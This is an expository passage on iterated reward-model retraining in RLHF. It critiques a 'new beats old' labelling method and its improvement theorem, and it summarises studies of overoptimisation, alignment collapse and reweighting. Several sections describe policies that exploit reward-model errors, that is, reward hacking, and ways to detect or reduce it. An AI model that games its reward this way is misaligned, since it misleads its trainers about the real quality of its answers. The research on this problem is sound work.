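In the E-step, the policy writes five responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the shortest response with an above-average score to the lowest-scoring response. In the M-step, the old and new policies answer another set of prompts. The method labels the new policy's answer as better in each pair and fits the reward model to these labels by maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

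Shi and colleagues add two safeguards. During the E-step, they save several versions of the policy and keep the version whose answers the current reward model most often prefers to the old policy's answers. Before the M-step, they discard pairs in which the reward model scores the old policy's answer higher by more than one standard deviation. In the experiments, they also restart the reward model from its original version each time they retrain it, and add pairs that the original reward model labelled.

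If both steps are exact, it is possible to work out what the reward model learns from "new beats old" labels. Let p_i and q_i be the probabilities that the old and new policies give to response i. Among pairs that contain responses i and j, the odds that i carries the winning label are q_i p_j to q_j p_i. The Bradley-Terry model matches these odds exactly when the score of each response is log(q_i / p_i) plus a constant. An exact policy step with a KL penalty sets q_i proportional to p_i · exp(r̂_i / β), so the new score is

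log(q_i / p_i) + constant = r̂_i / β + constant.

The M-step therefore reproduces the old reward model, including its errors, on a different scale. In the example with a correct, a vague and a confident wrong response, a step with β = 1 followed by retraining gives scores of 2, 1 and 3 again, up to a constant, so the confident wrong response still scores highest.

Real training steps aren't exact, and a neural network generalises from some prompts to others. The retrained model can therefore differ from the old one and may be better, but the labels contain no new judgement about which answers are good.

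### The monotonic-improvement theorem

Let R(π, r) be the average of reward r over the responses of policy π. The theorem in Shi and colleagues' paper states that

R(π_t, r_t) ≥ R(π_{t−1}, r_{t−1}),

provided that both steps are exact and the constructed labels are unbiased. The proof sketch combines two inequalities:

R(π_t, r_t) ≥ R(π_t, r_{t−1}) ≥ R(π_{t−1}, r_{t−1}).

The second inequality compares two policies under the same reward, so a suitable policy step can guarantee it. However, the proof sketch's lower bound for this step is the average of r · log π. If rewards are non-negative, this average is never positive, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero, and R is never negative. The bound therefore holds, but it generally doesn't equal R at the current policy, so raising it doesn't show that R has risen.

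In the first inequality, the policy stays fixed and the reward changes. Adding ten points to every score raises R by ten, although neither the policy nor the ranking of any two responses has changed. A rise in R is therefore not evidence of improvement. Under the theorem, the method also converges to a stationary point of R, but R has no such point if the scores are unlimited, because adding a positive constant to every score always raises R.

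The M-step maximises the likelihood of the preference labels, not R, and that likelihood depends only on differences between scores. Suppose the reward model gives the new answer 3 points and the old answer 1 point before retraining, and 2 and −2 afterwards. The predicted probability that the new answer wins rises from 88% to 98%, but the new policy's average score drops from 3 to 2. A higher likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee a higher average score, even if unreliable pairs are discarded.

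To assume the labels are unbiased is to assume that the answers labelled as better follow, on average, the distribution of responses that best reflects human preferences. This assumes much of what the method is supposed to achieve. If the policy step exploited an error in the reward model, the new answers may be worse, and the labels will be systematically wrong. The filter can't reliably remove these pairs because it relies on the reward model that made the error.

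### The gains and the fourth round

The method improved the policy considerably, although the theorem doesn't explain why. Shi and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and updated the policy twice, retraining the reward model between updates. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first update and 54.1% after the second. Three rounds of DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more prompts to train the policy.

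The retrained reward model also helped a different policy. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached an adjusted win rate of 46.8% when trained with it, compared with 42.0% with the original reward model. On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled response pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, mostly because of better results on reasoning. However, the policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 70.7%.

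In a longer experiment, Shi and colleagues split 40,000 prompts into four parts and trained the policy for four rounds. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the new policy's answer to the previous policy's.

| Round | Reward model prefers new policy | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
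| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth round, the reward model still rated the new policy higher, but the adjusted win rate fell by 4.6 percentage points. The win rate comes from GPT-4, so both measures in the table are model judgements, but only the reward model was used in training.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that training for too long can cause overoptimisation, so they stop when the reward model prefers the new policy on fewer than 60% of prompts. Here, that rule would have kept the policy from round three. The rule makes sense because the "new beats old" labels become less reliable as successive policies become more alike, and a win rate close to 50% is a sign of this.

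The evidence for the 60% threshold is weaker. Shi and colleagues chose it with reference to the first round's 63.5% and report the test on only one run. Any threshold between 57.7% and 63.5% would have stopped that run at the same point. A policy that exploits an error in the reward model can also pass the test easily. In the earlier example with bad, fair and good responses and a rare exploit, suppose each round has ten reward-weighted updates. According to the reward model, the policy after the second round wins 63% of comparisons with the policy after the first, counting ties as half, but the true value falls from 0.949 to 0.696. An acceptance test with human judgements could detect this fall.

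### A valid guarantee for self-made rewards

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a guarantee for training in which the policy supplies its own reward. The reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. Each round uses DPO-style training to increase this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy. They show that the error shrinks at about 1/√n with n samples per round, and that the influence of a poor starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

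In this theorem, however, the optimal response is the one to which the policy itself assigns the highest probability. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. Each exact round with a penalty strength of 1 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.69, then 0.84 and then 0.96. The policy becomes more consistent by giving the wrong answer more often.

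This kind of training can be useful if the most likely answer is usually right. Fu and colleagues cite experiments on reasoning tasks in which log-probability rewards did better than trained reward models. But their theorem doesn't establish when a policy's most likely answer is correct or when people would prefer it.

### Fresh labels in every round

New human judgements can contradict the old reward model much more easily than "new beats old" labels can. New human comparisons also cover the errors that training has made common. In the example with a rare exploit, about two of every 1,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses are between an exploit and another kind of response. After 20 updates, about 423 would be, so annotators who recognise the exploit as worthless would give the reward model plenty of evidence against it.

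*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated labelling with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, the large model labelled them, and a new reward model learned from the labels. The policy then trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most results use eight random seeds.

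In the first round, the large model's score rose and then collapsed, and was negative once the KL divergence from the starting policy exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the score no longer collapsed when the policy restarted from its original version each time. This held whether the reward model was trained on all the labels so far, only the latest ones, or a mixed sample of the same size as the latest set. The gap between the learned score and the large model's score also narrowed from round to round.

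Using all the labels worked best, but by the fourth round this option had four times as many comparisons as the other two, so its advantage may come mainly from the amount of data. Using only the latest labels also did much better than the first round with the same number of comparisons, so labels for the current policy's responses seem to help even without a larger dataset.

Most methods improved little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Comparing average scores didn't reveal all of the overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues also compared how scores from the learned reward model and the large model were distributed, and found that the distributions diverged again when the policy moved far from its starting point.

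Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, the damage from early overoptimisation persisted, and the average score from the large model didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a mixture of the latest policy's parameters and those of its previous starting point gave steady improvement, but couldn't recover the worst runs. Restarting discards useful progress, and it makes each round a new attempt with a better reward model rather than a further step in a single ascent.

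Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated retraining may not converge. Known theorems guarantee convergence to a stable reward model, one that retraining would leave unchanged, if the training loss is well behaved and small changes in the reward model cause sufficiently small changes in the policy's responses. Policy optimisation generally violates the second condition. In the answer-length example, retraining converges only if each round changes the length by less than 100 words per point of slope.

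### When accurate labels are not enough

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, found that a policy can settle away from the optimum even when every new label is correct. In a simulation with a known true reward, they trained a small neural network as the reward model and updated it with accurate scores for the current policy's actions. The policy first moved towards the optimum and then drifted away. By the time the reward model had corrected one overestimate, the policy had moved to a region where the reward model was still inaccurate.

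A larger reward model largely removed the problem, as did keeping all the earlier data, which let the policy approach the optimum even with the small model. Increasing the number of recent samples from 1 to 500 did not consistently help. These results suggest that using all the labels worked best for Wolf and colleagues partly because a reward model trained only on recent responses can forget what it learned about earlier ones.

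Gauthier and colleagues propose an objective that stays the same between rounds. For each policy, it takes the reward model that retraining on that policy's own responses would produce, averages its scores on those responses, and subtracts the usual KL penalty. If retraining minimises squared error and can shift all scores by a constant, this average equals the average true reward of the same responses. Maximising the objective would then maximise the average true reward, apart from the penalty. A Bradley-Terry fit leaves the constant undetermined, so the equality doesn't hold for preference data.

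Optimising this objective exactly would require calculating how every change in the policy affects the retrained reward model, which is impractical for large models. Gauthier and colleagues approximate the effect with a correction to each response's score. They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter language model, using another model to supply the preference labels and a third to judge truthfulness. With a correction based only on changes between successive reward models, the trained model won 54.6% of comparisons with standard training, excluding ties. With a correction that also used the labelling model's preferences to choose responses, it won 63.2%.

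### Old labels and automatic checks

A developer can also adapt a reward model without collecting new labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrain it on the original comparisons, weighting each pair of responses by the probability of both under the current policy divided by their probability under the original one. With unlimited data, this gives the same fit as training on new comparisons of the current policy's responses.

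On a summarisation task, a large reward model scored the resulting policy's summaries above the reference summaries in 73.6% of cases, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO and 57.1% for a method that retrained the reward model on automatically labelled new responses. This method did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings.

The reweighting explains only part of this improvement. Exact weights vary too much to use with limited data, so Ackermann and colleagues compressed them so that a ratio of a million to one became about 1.014. They also moved the reference policy for the KL penalty between rounds. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They note that even with corrected reward models, training won't necessarily converge to an optimal policy.

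When correct answers are available, an automatic check can provide new training data for the reward model without human annotators. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrains the reward model throughout training on mathematics problems. For each problem, it selects a response that a rule-based checker accepts, then uses another language model to change the response so that the final answer is wrong. The reward model learns to score the accepted response above the altered one.

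This design uses the checker only where it is reliable. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers. Hong and colleagues report that continued retraining reduced reward hacking and improved a small policy's average accuracy by 0.54%. Unlike the labels in Mutual-Taught, the checker's labels can show that a response the reward model scores highly is wrong, but the method requires problems with known answers.

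### EM on preference data

EM's guarantee does apply when the labels stay fixed and the hidden variable is part of a model of those labels. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses EM this way to find groups of annotators with different preferences. The hidden variable is each annotator's group, which corresponds to the coin in the opening example, and the annotator's choices correspond to one round of tosses.

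Each group has its own reward model. The E-step assigns every annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, and the M-step refits each reward model to the choices of its assigned annotators. Suppose an annotator chose the shorter answer in eight of ten comparisons. One reward model gives the shorter answer a probability of 0.7 in each comparison, and the other gives it 0.3. The ten choices are about 161 times as probable under the first model, so the E-step assigns the annotator to that group. Ordinary EM would divide the annotator between the groups, with a weight of 0.994 on the first.

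With this all-or-nothing assignment, the objective is the likelihood of the recorded choices given each annotator's group. The E-step can't lower it because it picks the best group for each annotator. The M-step can't lower it either, provided that refitting doesn't make the assigned choices less probable. If so, the likelihood never falls from one iteration to the next, because both steps use the same function and the same data, though the algorithm can still stop at a poor grouping.

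Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated users from two groups with different preferences, using judgements from GPT-4. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had placed every user in the right group. Separating the groups matters because a single reward model can represent a minority's preferences poorly. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, a single model predicted the majority's choices with 71.6% accuracy and the minority's with 42.0%.

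Policy training begins only after EM has finished. Each step improves the policy for the group that currently has the lowest average learned reward, with a KL penalty. In one test, the resulting policy beat the original model in 57.8% of comparisons by one group's standard and 55.6% by the other's. A policy trained with a single reward model on data with a ten-to-one majority scored 56.0% and 45.0%.

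The EM guarantee applies only to how well the reward model fits the annotators' choices. If both groups of annotators prefer confident wrong answers, the likelihood can rise at every iteration while the policy learns to give such answers.
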